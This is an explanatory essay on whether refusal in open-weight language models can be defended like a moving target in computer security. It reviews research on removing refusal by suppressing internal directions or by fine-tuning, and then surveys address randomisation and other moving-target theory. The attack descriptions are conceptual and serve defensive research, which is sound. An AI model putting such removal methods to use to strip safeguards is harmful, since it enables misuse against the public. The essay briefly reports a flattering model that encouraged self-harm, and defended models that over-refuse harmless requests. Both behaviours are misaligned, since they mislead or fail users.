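# Can refusal in language models be made a moving target for attackers who can inspect the weights?

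## Refusal inside a language model and the attacker who holds the weights

A language model refuses when it declines a request that its developers trained it to treat as harmful. A chat model asked to write text for bullying a child, for instance, will usually apologise, decline and suggest a counsellor. Refusal matters most in open-weight models, whose weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) anyone can download, because it is built into the weights and works without a company's server. It is also fairly easy to remove, and researchers have known since 2024 that someone who holds the weights can find the internal signal that carries refusal and weaken it. Several groups have since tried to make that signal harder to find or rely on by randomising, rotating or duplicating it, or by planting a decoy. Their work resembles moving target defence, the computer security practice of changing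 a system's configuration so that what an attacker has learned stops being useful.

### From weights to refusal

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes how likely each possible next token is. The weights determine how this computation runs and stay the same from one prompt to the next. Activations are the intermediate numbers the model computes while processing a text, so they change with each new text.

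A language model processes text through a stack of layers. Llama-3.1-8B, a mid-sized open model from Meta, has 32. For each token, the model keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream, which starts as a code for the token itself. Each layer updates this list by adding the output of attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and the output of a small network called an MLP, which works on each token separately.

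new stream = old stream + attention output + MLP output

Each layer adds to the stream rather than replacing it, so later layers can still use what an early layer added unless something cancels it. After the last layer, the model turns the stream into probabilities for the next token.

In the 14-billion-weight version of Qwen 2.5, an open model from Alibaba, each activation is a list of 5,120 numbers, or a point in a space of 5,120 dimensions. A direction in that space is a fixed pattern of change across all those numbers, and a single number measures how far an activation lies along it. Many concepts, such as sentiment or the language of a text, correspond at least roughly to directions. Researchers compare two directions by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

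A language model gains most of its knowledge in pretraining, when it learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. It learns to refuse later, in post-training, when its developers train it further on conversations and preferred answers, including refusals. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) describes how OpenAI filtered hazardous material out of the pretraining data for its open-weight gpt-oss models, cut several biology datasets by about half, and then applied safety post-training.

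Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, tracked the training of OLMo-3-7B, a model whose developer releases intermediate versions. The directions that separate moral from neutral text formed during pretraining and changed little in post-training, with a cosine similarity of about 0.76 between the earlier and later versions. For refusal the similarity was 0.155, only about twice that of a matched random comparison, so post-training had built the refusal signal mostly from scratch. This may not be true of all models. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, cite earlier work in which models often refused before any post-training, which would mean that post-training amplifies something already there.

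### One direction or many

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models from five families, with between 1.8 and 72 billion weights. In each model they found one direction in the residual stream along which harmful and harmless requests differed. When they suppressed it, models that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful test requests largely stopped refusing. When they strengthened it, the models refused harmless requests too. For example, Gemma 7B declined to list three health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga might be dangerous. These results suggest that the direction is both necessary and sufficient for refusal.

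This is the refusal direction, named only for what it does. Arditi and colleagues left open whether it represents refusal or something that precedes it, such as harm or danger. They presented their finding as an existence proof and warned that it might not hold for larger or later models.

With this finding, a white-box attacker, one who can read the weights and observe the activations, can permanently weaken this signal in a 70-billion-weight model for less than $5 of computing, and the altered model keeps nearly all of its abilities. Reblitz-Richardson offers a reason for this. In OLMo-3, the refusal direction lies among the tenth of dimensions where activations vary least, which the rest of the model hardly uses.

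Many components in different parts of the model write to the single refusal direction. In OLMo-3, the most important attention head supplied 11.7% of the signal that Reblitz-Richardson could attribute to heads, and it took 67 heads to reach 80%. *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* (2026) reports a similar distribution in four models, with the largest individual contributions from attention and a more diffuse contribution from the MLPs.

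Within a year, other groups found more than one direction. In *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) examined how safety training changed Llama 3 8B. They found a dominant direction that governed refusal and several smaller ones that strengthened or weakened the dominant one. The smaller directions represented features such as role-play and hypothetical storytelling.

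In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) found cones of refusal directions, with up to five dimensions, in every model they tested. A cone here is the set of all mixtures λ₁b₁ + … + λ_N b_N of a few basis directions b₁ to b_N, where no λ is negative, at least one is positive, and every mixture also controls refusal. As the number of dimensions rose, more of the directions inside the cones worked poorly, and this began at fewer dimensions in small models than in large ones.

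The directions in a cone might still all belong to one mechanism. Even directions at right angles can affect each other, because later layers mix them. When Wollschläger and colleagues suppressed one direction, a second at right angles to it also weakened in later layers. They therefore set a stricter test, representational independence, which requires that suppressing either direction leave the other's strength unchanged at every layer. Several directions passed, and each had some control over refusal, though those found later had less. Suppressing several together had more effect than suppressing one, which is decent evidence that they play different roles in refusal. The search used the same target answers for every direction, so it may have missed other kinds of mechanisms.

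The weights also show signs of redundancy. *Faithfulness to Refusal* (2026), an audit of methods for locating refusal, compared two ways of picking out the 1% of a network most relevant to refusal. The two selections overlapped by only 3 to 6% in all four models, yet the paper reports that either was enough to install refusal.

Joad and colleagues sorted refusals and near-refusals into 11 categories, from hate speech to questions too vague to answer, and found a separate direction for each. The typical cosine between two directions was 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were nearly at right angles. Strengthening any of the 11 had almost the same effect on how often the model refused. In Gemma 2 9B, it raised refusal of harmful requests to between 92 and 100%, and refusal of harmless ones to between 93 and 100%. The wording of the refusals differed, with some directions producing moral judgments and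 others brief statements of confusion. Suppressing the directions had less uniform effects. Suppressing one category's direction often left most refusals in place, but a component common to all the categories accounted for roughly 70 to 87% of refusals, depending on the model.

*On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (Wang, Miehling and colleagues, 2026) defines steering dimensionality as the smallest number of dimensions that gives reliable control over a behaviour. Control should improve up to that number and then level off. One dimension was enough for refusals that come from safety training, and several different single directions worked about equally well. Even five dimensions were not enough when the refusals came from an instruction to refuse everything. The tests covered two fairly small models.

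So the rival findings are mostly compatible. Many directions can carry refusal, but one is often enough to control safety refusals, which is what matters to an attacker. Removing refusal through directions is informally called abliteration. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) argues that a many-dimensional refusal signal does not by itself show that removal must deal with many dimensions. It also finds that newer open models are not uniformly harder to strip of refusal than their predecessors.

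Removing a single direction does not always eliminate refusal. When Reblitz-Richardson tried this on several models, refusal of harmful requests fell from 57.5% to zero in OLMo-3 and from 100% to zero in Qwen2.5-7B, but only from 90% to 47.5% in Llama-3.1-8B. In GPT-OSS-20B, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, no single direction worked, and the best result that kept the output coherent reversed only 4% of refusals. Spreading refusal out can evidently defeat this kind of removal, at least in one model, but that model may still be vulnerable to other kinds. In its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI assumes that attackers may fine-tune a released model, which means training it further on their own examples. OpenAI built fine-tuned versions of the larger model to see how dangerous they could become.

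### A published file, a stolen copy and a hosted service

What an attacker can do with these facts depends on where the model runs. *INSEP* (Brugere, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a study that compares seven defences, lists the controls that a host can put around a model: input filters, rate limits, monitoring and revocable access. Published weights have none of these controls. The developer may ship a filter with the weights, but a user can trivially switch it off, as *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out.

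A developer also cannot recall weights after releasing them. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a hosted model, after outside evaluators found it excessively flattering and prone to encouraging self-harm. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, which users were downloading more than three million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. The attacker also has the advantage of moving second. In the threat model that Brugere and colleagues use, the defender acts once, before release, and the attacker then works offline, unobserved, with as much computing as the task needs.

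Someone who steals a hosted model's weights is in almost the same position. The filters and monitoring stay on the company's servers, and the stolen copy doesn't change when the company updates its own. The difference is that the thief has to break in first, and there is little published evidence on how hard that is. *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024) objects that criminals have much easier ways to misuse a model than stealing it and will take the easiest. That is plausible for ordinary criminals but less so for a state that wants an unrestricted model, and no measurements support it.

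Users of a hosted service normally exchange text with the model and can't see its weights or activations. The host can identify customers, watch for misuse, close accounts and replace the model quickly. Some hosts sell fine-tuning as a service, which gives customers some of a white-box attacker's power, though under supervision. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that malicious actors may use an open model to find flaws in similar closed models, because the host's controls would make those flaws harder to find in the closed models directly.

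### What an attack costs

Casper and colleagues write that an attacker can undo any model's safeguards with enough fine-tuning on enough data, and that a practical defence can therefore at best make the work sufficiently onerous. Assessing such a defence requires specifying which resources the attacker must use.

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, many users lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards, and highly motivated actors are the greater concern. But one skilled person can remove safeguards on behalf of many others. Public tools now automate refusal removal, and thousands of open text models with their safeguards already disabled are available for download. Adding a dangerous ability that the model never had is harder. It takes a suitable dataset as well as computing and expertise, as *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) notes.

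Computing is the easiest part of an attack to price, but perhaps the least informative about how hard the attack is. If removing refusal from the undefended model costs $5, a defence that multiplies that cost by a hundred raises it to only $500. Time matters mainly when something can change while the attacker works. A host may patch the model or close the account, but an attacker who has downloaded the weights can keep working on the same file.

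Loss of model quality can matter more than either, because an attacker wants a capable model. Arditi and colleagues compared the largest model of each family before and after removing refusal. Scores on general knowledge, science questions and school mathematics rose or fell by at most 1.5 percentage points, while scores on TruthfulQA, a test of common falsehoods, fell by 1 to 3.5 points. Llama-3.1-8B lost more accuracy in Reblitz-Richardson's tests. Its accuracy on moral judgments dropped from 75% to about 60%, while random changes of the same size left it near 75%. The drop apparently occurred because that model's refusal signal is entangled with its broader moral content, which is one of the few things known to make removing refusal damage a model.

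The last part is repeating the attack on other copies of the model. When every copy is identical, one successful attack works on all of them, and the attacker can share the result. If each copy carried refusal in a different place, the attacker might have to start again with each one, but everyone who downloads a model from a public website gets the same file.

### How researchers tell whether refusal survived

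The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that the attacked model answers. This rate can depend on the model's system prompt and on how replies are scored. In tests by Arditi and colleagues, the same alteration to Llama-2 7B scored 22.6% with the default system prompt, a block of standing instructions from the developer, and 79.9% without it. The second figure is the relevant one for an attacker who holds the weights, because they can remove the prompt. Early studies counted a reply as a refusal if it contained a stock phrase such as an apology. Brugere and colleagues note that this method tends to overstate attack success, because a reply can omit the apology and still give no real help.

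A low attack success rate can also mean that the model no longer works. A classifier that checks for harmful content will label gibberish, evasions, off-topic replies and blanket refusals as safe. In tests by Brugere and colleagues, one defended version of Llama-3.2-1B had a harm score of 0.003 on a scale from 0 to 1, but it also refused 86% of harmless requests. Researchers call this over-refusal and measure it with harmless questions that sound alarming. Another defended model, asked for help with a controversial blog headline, replied that it was not sure what "controversial" and "strong emotions" meant.

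The same confusion can make an attack look more successful than it is if only missing refusals are counted. When Reblitz-Richardson removed directions from GPT-OSS-20B, one removal stopped 88% of refusals, but only by making the output incoherent.

Brugere and colleagues guard against broken models by multiplying three terms:

score = (1 − harm) × min(coherence, directness, 1 − over-refusal) × min(1, knowledge score after ÷ knowledge score before)

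Coherence is the share of replies that are well-formed text, and directness is the share that answer the question asked. The knowledge score comes from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects. Taking the minimum in the middle term keeps a good result on one measure from offsetting a bad one on another. The over-refusing Llama could therefore reach at most about 0.14, and it scored 0.087, compared with 0.376 for the same model with no defence.

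The harm term can be an average over several attacks or the result of the worst one. A defence that holds against four attacks and fails against the fifth scores well on the average, but an attacker who can try all five will use the fifth.

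## How a moving target raises the cost of an attack

Removing refusal takes little effort partly because the refusal signal is in the same place in every copy of the model and doesn't move after an attacker finds it. Ordinary software used to have a similar weakness. A program keeps its code and data at numbered places in memory, called addresses, and these were once the same on every machine that ran the program. An attacker could study a private copy, note the addresses an attack needed, and use them to attack other machines.

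Address space layout randomisation (ASLR) puts regions of a program's memory at random addresses each time the program starts. The operating system keeps track of where everything is, so the program runs as before. An attack that relies on a fixed address reaches the wrong place and usually crashes the program. PaX, a Linux security project, released the first version in 2000, and all the major desktop operating systems have since adopted some form of it. ASLR is the most widely used moving target defence, and it is the main example in most of the theory.

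### A secret key and an attacker who probes

Evans, Nguyen-Tuong and Knight (2011), in *Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses*, model the contest between attacker and defender. The defender runs a service S, such as a web server, with a flaw that the attacker knows about and the defender does not. Before starting the service, the defender picks a secret key k at random and uses it to transform S into a variant, written here as S_k. In ASLR the key is the random distance by which a memory region has moved. The transformation has to do two things:

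for every legitimate input x, S_k(x) ≈ S(x)

for every attack input a of the targeted kind, S_k(a) ≠ S(a), and the result is harmless

Here ≈ means "equivalent for practical purposes", so normal users should notice no difference. But S_k still has the flaw, so an attacker who learns k can build an adjusted attack a_k that does to S_k what the original attack did to S. The defence therefore works only while k stays secret, and only against attacks that depend on what k changes.

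The attacker probes the service for information about the key k, constructs an attack from what the probes reveal, and then launches it. In a static defence the key never changes, so the attacker can take as long as necessary. A moving target defence replaces k with a new random key from time to time. If the key changes before the attack has finished, the attack fails, even if the attacker had the old key exactly right.

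Suppose that the key has N bits of entropy, which means 2^N equally likely values, and that the attacker knows nothing about it and must get all of it right. Then the chance that a single guess succeeds is

Pr[guess = k] = 1/2^N

### Why movement at most doubles the guessing

With 16 bits there are 2^16 = 65,536 possible keys. If the key stays fixed, the attacker can cross off each wrong guess and never repeat it. The right key is equally likely to turn up on the first try, the last, or any in between, so the average number of tries is

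(1 + 65,536) ÷ 2 ≈ 32,768

Now suppose the defender picks a new key after every try. Changing it more often would not make guessing any harder. A wrong guess no longer rules out a key, because that key may be the right one on the next try. Every try therefore has the same 1 in 65,536 chance of success, and the attacker needs 65,536 tries on average.

So constant movement doubles the attacker's work, and slower movement adds less. An attacker is certain to find a fixed key within 65,536 tries, whereas a key that changes every time has about a 37% chance of surviving that many. This doesn't help the defender much, because the attacker can keep trying.

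Consistent with this arithmetic, Evans and colleagues conclude later in the chapter that re-keying adds at most one bit of entropy against guessing, which at most doubles the attacker's work. They note that this matters little whether the key is short or long. An attack that takes minutes would still take minutes, and one that would take centuries is already impractical. The defender could get the same benefit by making a fixed key one bit longer, and going from 16 bits to 28 would multiply the work by 4,096.

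An attacker can also reduce the number of tries by designing an attack that works for many keys at once. If each attack works for 128 neighbouring keys, a 16-bit key has only 512 effective values, the same as a 9-bit key. Moving the key still only doubles the work, from about 256 tries to 512.

### Attacks that movement does disrupt

Some attacks work without the attacker knowing the key, so changing it does not stop them. Evans and colleagues call an attack circumvention when it relies only on parts of the system that the key does not alter. In a deputy attack, the attacker gets the program to apply the secret transformation to the malicious input. This still works after the key changes because the program always applies the current one.

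Changing the key can help a good deal when the attacker has to learn it before using it. Some flaws leak an address, for example, and a new key makes that address useless. But the defender has to change the key quickly, because attackers can automate building the attack, and the gap between leak and attack may be only two round trips across the network. Evans and colleagues thought re-keying that fast would impose too much overhead on most services.

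A moving target helps most against incremental attacks, in which the attacker learns the key piece by piece. One example is a key of four bytes, each with 256 possible values. Guessing the whole key at once would take about two billion tries on average. If the attacker can tell when a single byte is right, they need at most 4 × 256 = 1,024 probes, and about 514 on average. Changing the key forces the attacker to start again from the first byte.

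Suppose that the defender changes the key after every m probes, with m no larger than 256. The attacker then has to find all four bytes within m probes. The four successful probes can fall among the m in C(m,4) ways, where C(m,4) is the number of ways to choose 4 things from m, and there are 256^4 possible keys. The chance of success before the key changes is therefore

P(m) = C(m,4) ÷ 256^4

The table follows from this formula.

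| Key changes after | Chance of success within 1,024 probes | Average probes needed |
|---|---|---|
| never | certain | about 514 |
| 100 probes | 1 in 110 | about 110,000 |
| 50 probes | 1 in 930 | about 930,000 |
| 25 probes | 1 in 8,300 | about 8.5 million |
| 4 probes | 1 in 17 million | about 17 billion |

At four probes per key, the attacker must get every byte right on the first attempt, so the key regains its full 32-bit strength. Evans and colleagues call the 50-probe and 100-probe rates ineffective because the attacker's chance of success soon passes 90%. That judgment seems a little harsh, since even the 100-probe rate multiplies the attacker's average work by about 200, but it is fair for a server that restarts after every crash and lets an attacker send thousands of probes. Evans and colleagues also cite an experiment in which changing keys of this kind every tenth of a second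 slowed programs by 14% on average.

Combining defences can also multiply the attacker's work if the attacker cannot test them separately. Evans and colleagues take a memory layout with 24 bits of entropy and add a secret encoding of the program's instructions, which on its own an attacker could break one byte at a time. An attacker who must guess the address and the byte together has to search 24 + 8 = 32 bits. If the attacker can test each alone, the total work is the sum of the two searches, which is hardly more than the 24-bit search. The encoding adds nothing against attacks that reuse the program's own code, because they don't need to break it.

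### Coverage, unpredictability and timeliness

Hobson, Okhravi and colleagues (2014), in *On the Challenges of Effective Movement*, set out three conditions a moving target defence must meet. They divide whatever an attacker could exploit into a static part S (no longer the service) and a dynamic part D. The conditions rely mainly on two quantities from information theory. The entropy H(D) is the attacker's uncertainty about D. The mutual information I(X;Y) is the amount by which knowing Y reduces uncertainty about X, and it is zero when Y does not help predict X.

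**Coverage** asks whether the defender is moving the right things:

I(D;S) = 0 and S is not exploitable

Studying the fixed part must tell the attacker nothing about the moving part, and the fixed part alone must not be enough for an attack. Hobson and colleagues treat coverage as all or nothing because the share of a system that moves can be a misleading measure of protection. If half of a system moves but the fixed half reveals where everything else has gone, the system is as easy to attack as one in which nothing moves. Many Linux programs of the time failed this test, because ASLR moved their libraries but left the main program at a fixed address with enough usable code for an attack.

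**Unpredictability** asks whether there are enough places to move to:

H(D) ≫ 0

A moving target must leave the attacker with a lot of uncertainty, and the amount needed depends on how many guesses the attacker can make. On 64-bit Linux, Hobson and colleagues counted 28 bits of randomness in the location of shared libraries, 22 for the stack (a program's working memory for function calls) and only 13, or 8,192 possibilities, for the heap, where programs store most other data. Even the 28 bits gave less protection than they appeared to, because the libraries moved together as a block, so finding one revealed the location of all the others.

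**Timeliness** asks whether the defender moves soon enough:

for every time τ up to t₀, I(D at time t₀ + T; D at time τ) = 0

Here t₀ is the attacker's latest chance to observe the system, and T is the time an attack takes once the attacker has all the necessary information. The condition is that nothing the attacker has observed up to t₀ helps predict the system's state when the attack takes effect. ASLR usually fails this condition because it picks addresses when a program starts and doesn't change them while the program runs, which on a server can be months. A single leak therefore stays useful until the next restart.

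A defence needs all three. A 16-bit key that changes after every probe is timely but still falls to about 65,536 guesses, while one leak defeats a 28-bit key that never changes, even though it is hard to guess. Hobson and colleagues considered poor timing the greatest flaw in the defences they had seen, and the easiest to miss, because a design that moves on a timer looks timely even if nobody has worked out when the attacker observes and acts. An attacker may watch without sending anything the defender could detect. Someone who has downloaded a model's weights can watch indefinitely, so the timing condition is hard to meet for open models.

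Two experiments illustrate how timing and predictability affect a moving-target defence. *MTD-Playground* (2026) tested a defence that repeatedly changes the routes traffic takes through a small company-style network. With short intervals between changes, only 4 to 20% of attacks succeeded, and they took between 160 and 311 seconds. *Diversifying Moving Target Defense Against Adaptive Attacks Through Factorized Diffusion* (2026) studied power grids, where defenders change the grid's settings so that forged sensor readings stand out. Detection became less reliable as the attacker collected more past measurements. Reliability fell most when the defender chose each change by weighing costs against benefits, and less when the choices varied more. A defender who always picks the change with the best trade-off may repeat the same few changes, which the attacker can learn to expect.

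### Does more entropy mean more security?

Of the three conditions, unpredictability is the easiest to put a number on, and it's tempting to use that number as a measure of the whole defence. Zhuang, DeLoach and Ou (2014), in *Towards a Theory of Moving Target Defense*, had often heard other researchers assume that a more random system is a safer one. They wrote the assumption down as the entropy hypothesis: the greater the entropy of a system's configuration, the more effective the defence. For a system whose valid configurations s have probabilities p(s), the entropy is

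H = −Σ p(s) log₂ p(s)

The entropy of a system's configuration is greatest when every setting varies independently and each of its values is equally likely. For example, two operating systems and three versions of a service give six combinations, or about 2.6 bits, if every version runs on both systems. If each version runs on only one system, three combinations remain, or about 1.6 bits. Only valid configurations count, meaning those in which the system can still do its job.

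Zhuang and colleagues said they had not proved the hypothesis. Their theory described the defended system, and they left the attacker, how often the system moves, and how long each move takes for later work. The analysis of guessing supports the hypothesis in the case where every configuration is equally strong and the attacker can only guess whole keys. Each extra bit then doubles the attacker's work.

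Outside that case it often fails. Okhravi, Hobson and colleagues (2014), in *Finding Focus in the Blur of Moving-Target Techniques*, say that entropy measures give a "narrow and often misleading view" of how well a defence works. Their example is again a 16-bit key. On a web server that restarts automatically after each crash, an attacker can find the key within minutes. If a person has to restart the program after every wrong guess, the same 16 bits, or even fewer, may be enough protection because the attacker gets fewer guesses.

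Adding configurations can make a system weaker. Okhravi and colleagues consider an application that moves among three computing platforms. If it moves faster than an attack can finish, the attacker needs a working attack on more than one platform. If it moves more slowly, the attacker can wait for it to reach the weakest platform, and the defender would have done better to keep it on one.

Anderson and Mitchell (2015), in *Parameterizing Moving Target Defenses*, turned this into a formula for systems that rotate among platforms:

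chance of success = (1 − (1 − e)^o) × (1 − p)^i, where i = (c ÷ h) × (o ÷ 2)

The number of configurations is o, and e is the chance that the attacker has a working attack for a given configuration. The first bracket is the chance that at least one configuration is vulnerable, and it grows with o. The attacker wants to stay inside the system for a time c, but the defender resets the system every h hours, so the attacker has to break in i times. Each break-in has a chance p of being detected. The second bracket is the chance of escaping detection every time, and it shrinks as o grows.

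In a simple model, an attacker has a 10% chance of having an attack for each configuration, each break-in has a 1% chance of being detected, the operation lasts 24 hours and resets are hourly. With one configuration, the attacker succeeds 8.9% of the time. Going to six raises the entropy from zero to 2.6 bits, but it also raises the attacker's success rate to about 23%. The rate returns to its starting level at about 19 configurations, and rotation helps the defender only beyond that number. The model assumes that weaknesses in different platforms are independent, which may not hold for related systems. Still, it seems right that adding variants can help the attacker in any defence whose variants differ in quality. ASLR largely avoids this problem because moving a program to another address gives it no new flaws.

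Entropy can also be the wrong measure because it describes the whole system, whereas an attacker may need only a small part of it. Hobson and colleagues discuss a technique that randomly chooses whether to insert a do-nothing instruction before each instruction in a program. A program of 1,000 instructions has 2^1000 variants, or 1,000 bits of entropy, but the position of each instruction depends only on the insertions before it. The tenth instruction can be in at most 11 places, so an attacker who needs only that one has very little to guess.

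Links between parts of a system cause a similar loss. If a memory region with 13 bits of entropy contains the address of something in a region with 28, an attacker who finds the first region can read the location of the second. *Effective Entropy* (2014) proposes a measure of memory randomisation that accounts for these links.

A more recent form of the criticism is that an attacker may be able to tell configurations apart from outside. *ε-Indistinguishability In Moving Target Defense* (2026) points out that a cloud service can easily have a dozen components to vary, which with four versions of each gives 4^12, or about 17 million, configurations. But in two cloud systems that the paper tested, observable behaviour revealed which configuration was active. An attacker who can recognise the active configuration doesn't need to guess it, and the paper concludes that the nominal number of configurations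 is not by itself a security metric.

### Shuffling, diversity and redundancy

*Toward Proactive, Adaptive Defense* (Cho, Sharma and colleagues, 2019) divides the moves into three kinds. One is shuffling, which rearranges or randomises what is already there so that the attacker's information goes out of date. Examples are ASLR and giving a computer a new network address every few minutes.

Diversity provides the same function through different implementations. A website might run on several kinds of server software, or an application might move from Windows to Linux. An attack written for one implementation may not work on another. But creating alternatives that are different enough takes effort, and the number of useful operating systems is limited.

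Redundancy keeps several copies of a component, or several routes to the same result, so that the service continues when one fails. It improves reliability more directly than it improves secrecy, and Anderson and Mitchell note that people do not usually count it as moving target defence.

Shuffling, diversity and redundancy depend on each other. Cho and colleagues observe that shuffling among only one or two types of software has limited benefit. They also warn that redundancy without diversity can help the attacker, since each extra copy with the same flaw is another way in.

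Combining redundancy with diversity can protect a program without a secret, even if the attacker knows the whole design. Evans and colleagues describe N-variant systems, which run several differently transformed copies of a program side by side and give each the same input. For example, one copy might use only addresses that begin with 0 and the other only addresses that begin with 1. No single address is valid in both, so an attack that depends on one must fail in at least one copy, and a monitor detects that the copies now behave differently. This defense requires running everything at least twice, and attacks that don't depend on addresses still get through.

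Deception is closely related to moving-target defense. Cho and colleagues distinguish the two by whether they rely on false information. A decoy leads the attacker to believe something false, while a moving target makes true information go out of date. They expect decoys to take fewer resources than constant movement but to lose their value once the attacker recognizes them. Anderson and Mitchell cite a study in which decoys hindered an attacker's reconnaissance more than shuffled addresses did, and combining the two worked best.

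### What, how and when to move

The designer of a moving target defence must decide what to move, how to move it and when. In *A Survey of Moving Target Defenses for Network Security*, Sengupta, Chowdhary and colleagues (2019) describe these choices as a triple ⟨M, T, C⟩. C is the set of configurations, M is the rule that picks the next configuration based on the earlier ones, and T is the timing rule. They say M must be random, because an attacker who watches a fixed sequence for long enough will learn it.

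The choice of what to move largely determines coverage, and M and C together determine unpredictability. For timing, Cho and colleagues distinguish defences that move on a schedule, defences that move in response to an event such as an alarm, and hybrids of the two. Moving on a schedule works against an undetected attacker, but it uses resources even when there is no attack and can interrupt the service. Moving in response to events uses fewer resources but depends on detection.

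A crash is a good trigger because a wrong guess against ASLR usually causes one. Evans and colleagues warn that a sophisticated attacker may be able to probe without setting off the trigger, and favour combining event triggers with a timer.

All of these choices are limited by how much they slow programs down. Hobson and colleagues argue that a defence that works only with some probability should slow programs less than one that always works. They cite a tool that gives C programs complete memory safety and slows them by 116% on average. There would be no reason to use a randomisation scheme that slowed programs more than that, and users rarely accept a slowdown of more than a few per cent.

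## How moving target defences have failed

Designers often limit a moving target defence to keep a system fast and compatible with older software, for example by using fewer bits of randomness or leaving out a region of memory. Many of the published failures start with such a compromise. Each failure breaks at least one of the conditions that Hobson and colleagues set out: coverage, unpredictability and timeliness.

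### Too few positions

Entropy exhaustion occurs when a defence has so few distinct configurations that an attacker can quickly try them all. Shacham, Page and colleagues (2004), in *On the Effectiveness of Address-Space Randomization*, demonstrated it on Apache, a web server, running under PaX's version of ASLR. On their 32-bit machine, PaX varied only 16 of the 32 address bits in the region that held shared libraries. Another 12 had to stay fixed because the machine handles memory in pages that start at round addresses, and PaX left the top 4 fixed so that programs could still reserve large blocks. The then-current version of Apache had no known flaw of the right kind, so the researchers added one modelled on a real flaw in an Oracle product. Over ten trials, the attack took 216 seconds on average, with a range of 29 to 810 seconds.

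Apache's design made guessing easier because the child processes that handle connections inherit the parent's memory layout. A wrong guess crashed one child, and Apache started another with the same layout. Earlier attacks of this type also needed an address from a second region with 24 bits of entropy, so an attacker who had to guess both addresses together faced 40 bits. Shacham and colleagues found an attack that didn't need the second address, which left only 16 bits to guess.

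A reply on the Dailydave security mailing list, signed "Brad", objected that the result depended on unrealistically favourable conditions, including an Apache server that accepted 150 connections at once. The objection is fair about speed, since Shacham and colleagues say this limit determined how fast the attack ran, although 150 was Apache's default. But the average number of guesses, 32,768, doesn't depend on the number of connections. At one guess per second, the search would take only about nine hours.

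PaX's developers had suggested adding a program that watches for crashes and reacts to them. Shacham and colleagues doubted that this would help. An administrator could hardly diagnose the problem in 216 seconds, and if the watcher shut the server down, anyone who could crash the server could take it offline. If the watcher reacted only after ten crashes in a minute, the attacker could make nine guesses a minute and finish in about two and a half days on average. Okhravi and colleagues were more hopeful about 16 bits of randomness when a person has to restart the program after each crash. Which view is right seems to depend on the system, since some owners can tolerate the downtime and an online shop probably can't.

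Padding is one way to make a single guess cover many positions. In an example from Evans and colleagues, malicious code has 127 bytes of do-nothing instructions in front of it. The attack works if the program lands on the start of the code or anywhere in the padding, so one guess covers 128 positions. The uncertainty that remains is the effective entropy:

effective entropy = N − log₂ w

Here N is the original entropy in bits and w is the number of equally likely positions that one guess covers. If a guess covers 128 bytes and the defence can use every byte as a position, w is 128 and the loss is 7 bits. If the defence moves things in steps of four bytes, the same guess covers only 32 positions and the loss is 5 bits. Some attacks on web browsers filled so much of the memory with copies of the malicious code that they often succeeded on the first attempt.

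Entropy can also fall by accident. *The Illusion of Randomness* (2024) measured memory layouts on Linux before and after version 5.18, which began handling memory in larger blocks to improve speed. Entropy fell from 28.8 bits to 19.0 for large shared libraries but did not change for small ones. At the paper's assumed rate of 300 guesses a second, trying every position for a large library would have taken about 19 days before the change and about 30 minutes after it.

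A computer that is short of random numbers may keep choosing the same position, however many it has to choose from. *A Security Perspective on Unikernels* (2019) describes this problem in unikernels, stripped-down systems that run a single application on virtual hardware, where supposedly random values can persist across restarts. An attacker can also cause the shortage. *Exploiting Interfaces of Secure Encrypted Virtual Machines* (2020) shows that a malicious host can restrict a virtual machine's sources of randomness until its random defences use fixed values. One of those defences relies on a secret of up to 56 bits, far too many to guess, but the number of bits doesn't matter if the value never changes. Adding positions, which solves entropy exhaustion, therefore doesn't help. The machine needs a better source of randomness, such as the generator built into many processors, which two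 of the unikernel systems adopted.

### Shuffling that an attacker can predict

Even a defence with many configurations fails the unpredictability condition if an attacker can work out which configuration comes next. Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre, and Purdue University tested this on MIL-STD-1553, a network standard that connects radar, flight controls and other equipment on many aircraft and spacecraft. The standard provides only 31 device addresses and no encryption or authentication.

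*Moving Target Defense for Space Systems* (Jenkins, Vugrin and colleagues, 2023) explains how Sandia's defence shuffles the addresses. All the devices share a secret key and use it to generate the same table. Each column lists the 31 addresses in a random order, one of 31! (about 8 × 10³³) possible orders. Every so often, a message tells the devices which column to use next, and each one looks up its new address there.

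Researchers at Sandia National Laboratories recorded traffic between two devices under different address-shuffling routines. A team at Purdue used the logs to train a long short-term memory network, a type of neural network that learns patterns in sequences, to predict the next addresses. Sandia's *Hackers could try to take over a military aircraft* reports that the network could predict the next three addresses under the first routine, with a Matthews correlation coefficient of 0.9. Under a second, more dynamic routine it scored 0.2, which a Sandia researcher described as close to random.

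The Matthews correlation coefficient measures how well predictions match what actually happened. For yes-or-no predictions, the formula is

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) ÷ √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP and TN count the correct "yes" and "no" predictions, and FP and FN count the wrong ones. A perfect predictor scores 1 and random guessing scores about 0. The coefficient is harder to inflate than plain accuracy. If an address changes in only 5% of messages, a program that always predicts "no change" is right 95% of the time, but its coefficient is 0 by convention. The coefficient also has a version for predictions with more than two possible answers, such as 31 addresses.

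Jenkins and colleagues found that the rule for choosing addresses had the largest effect on unpredictability, while adding columns to the table or replacing it more often made little apparent difference. In the simplest of Sandia's routines, a device always looks up its original address, so a given column always produces the same result. In another, it looks up its current address, so the result also depends on earlier moves.

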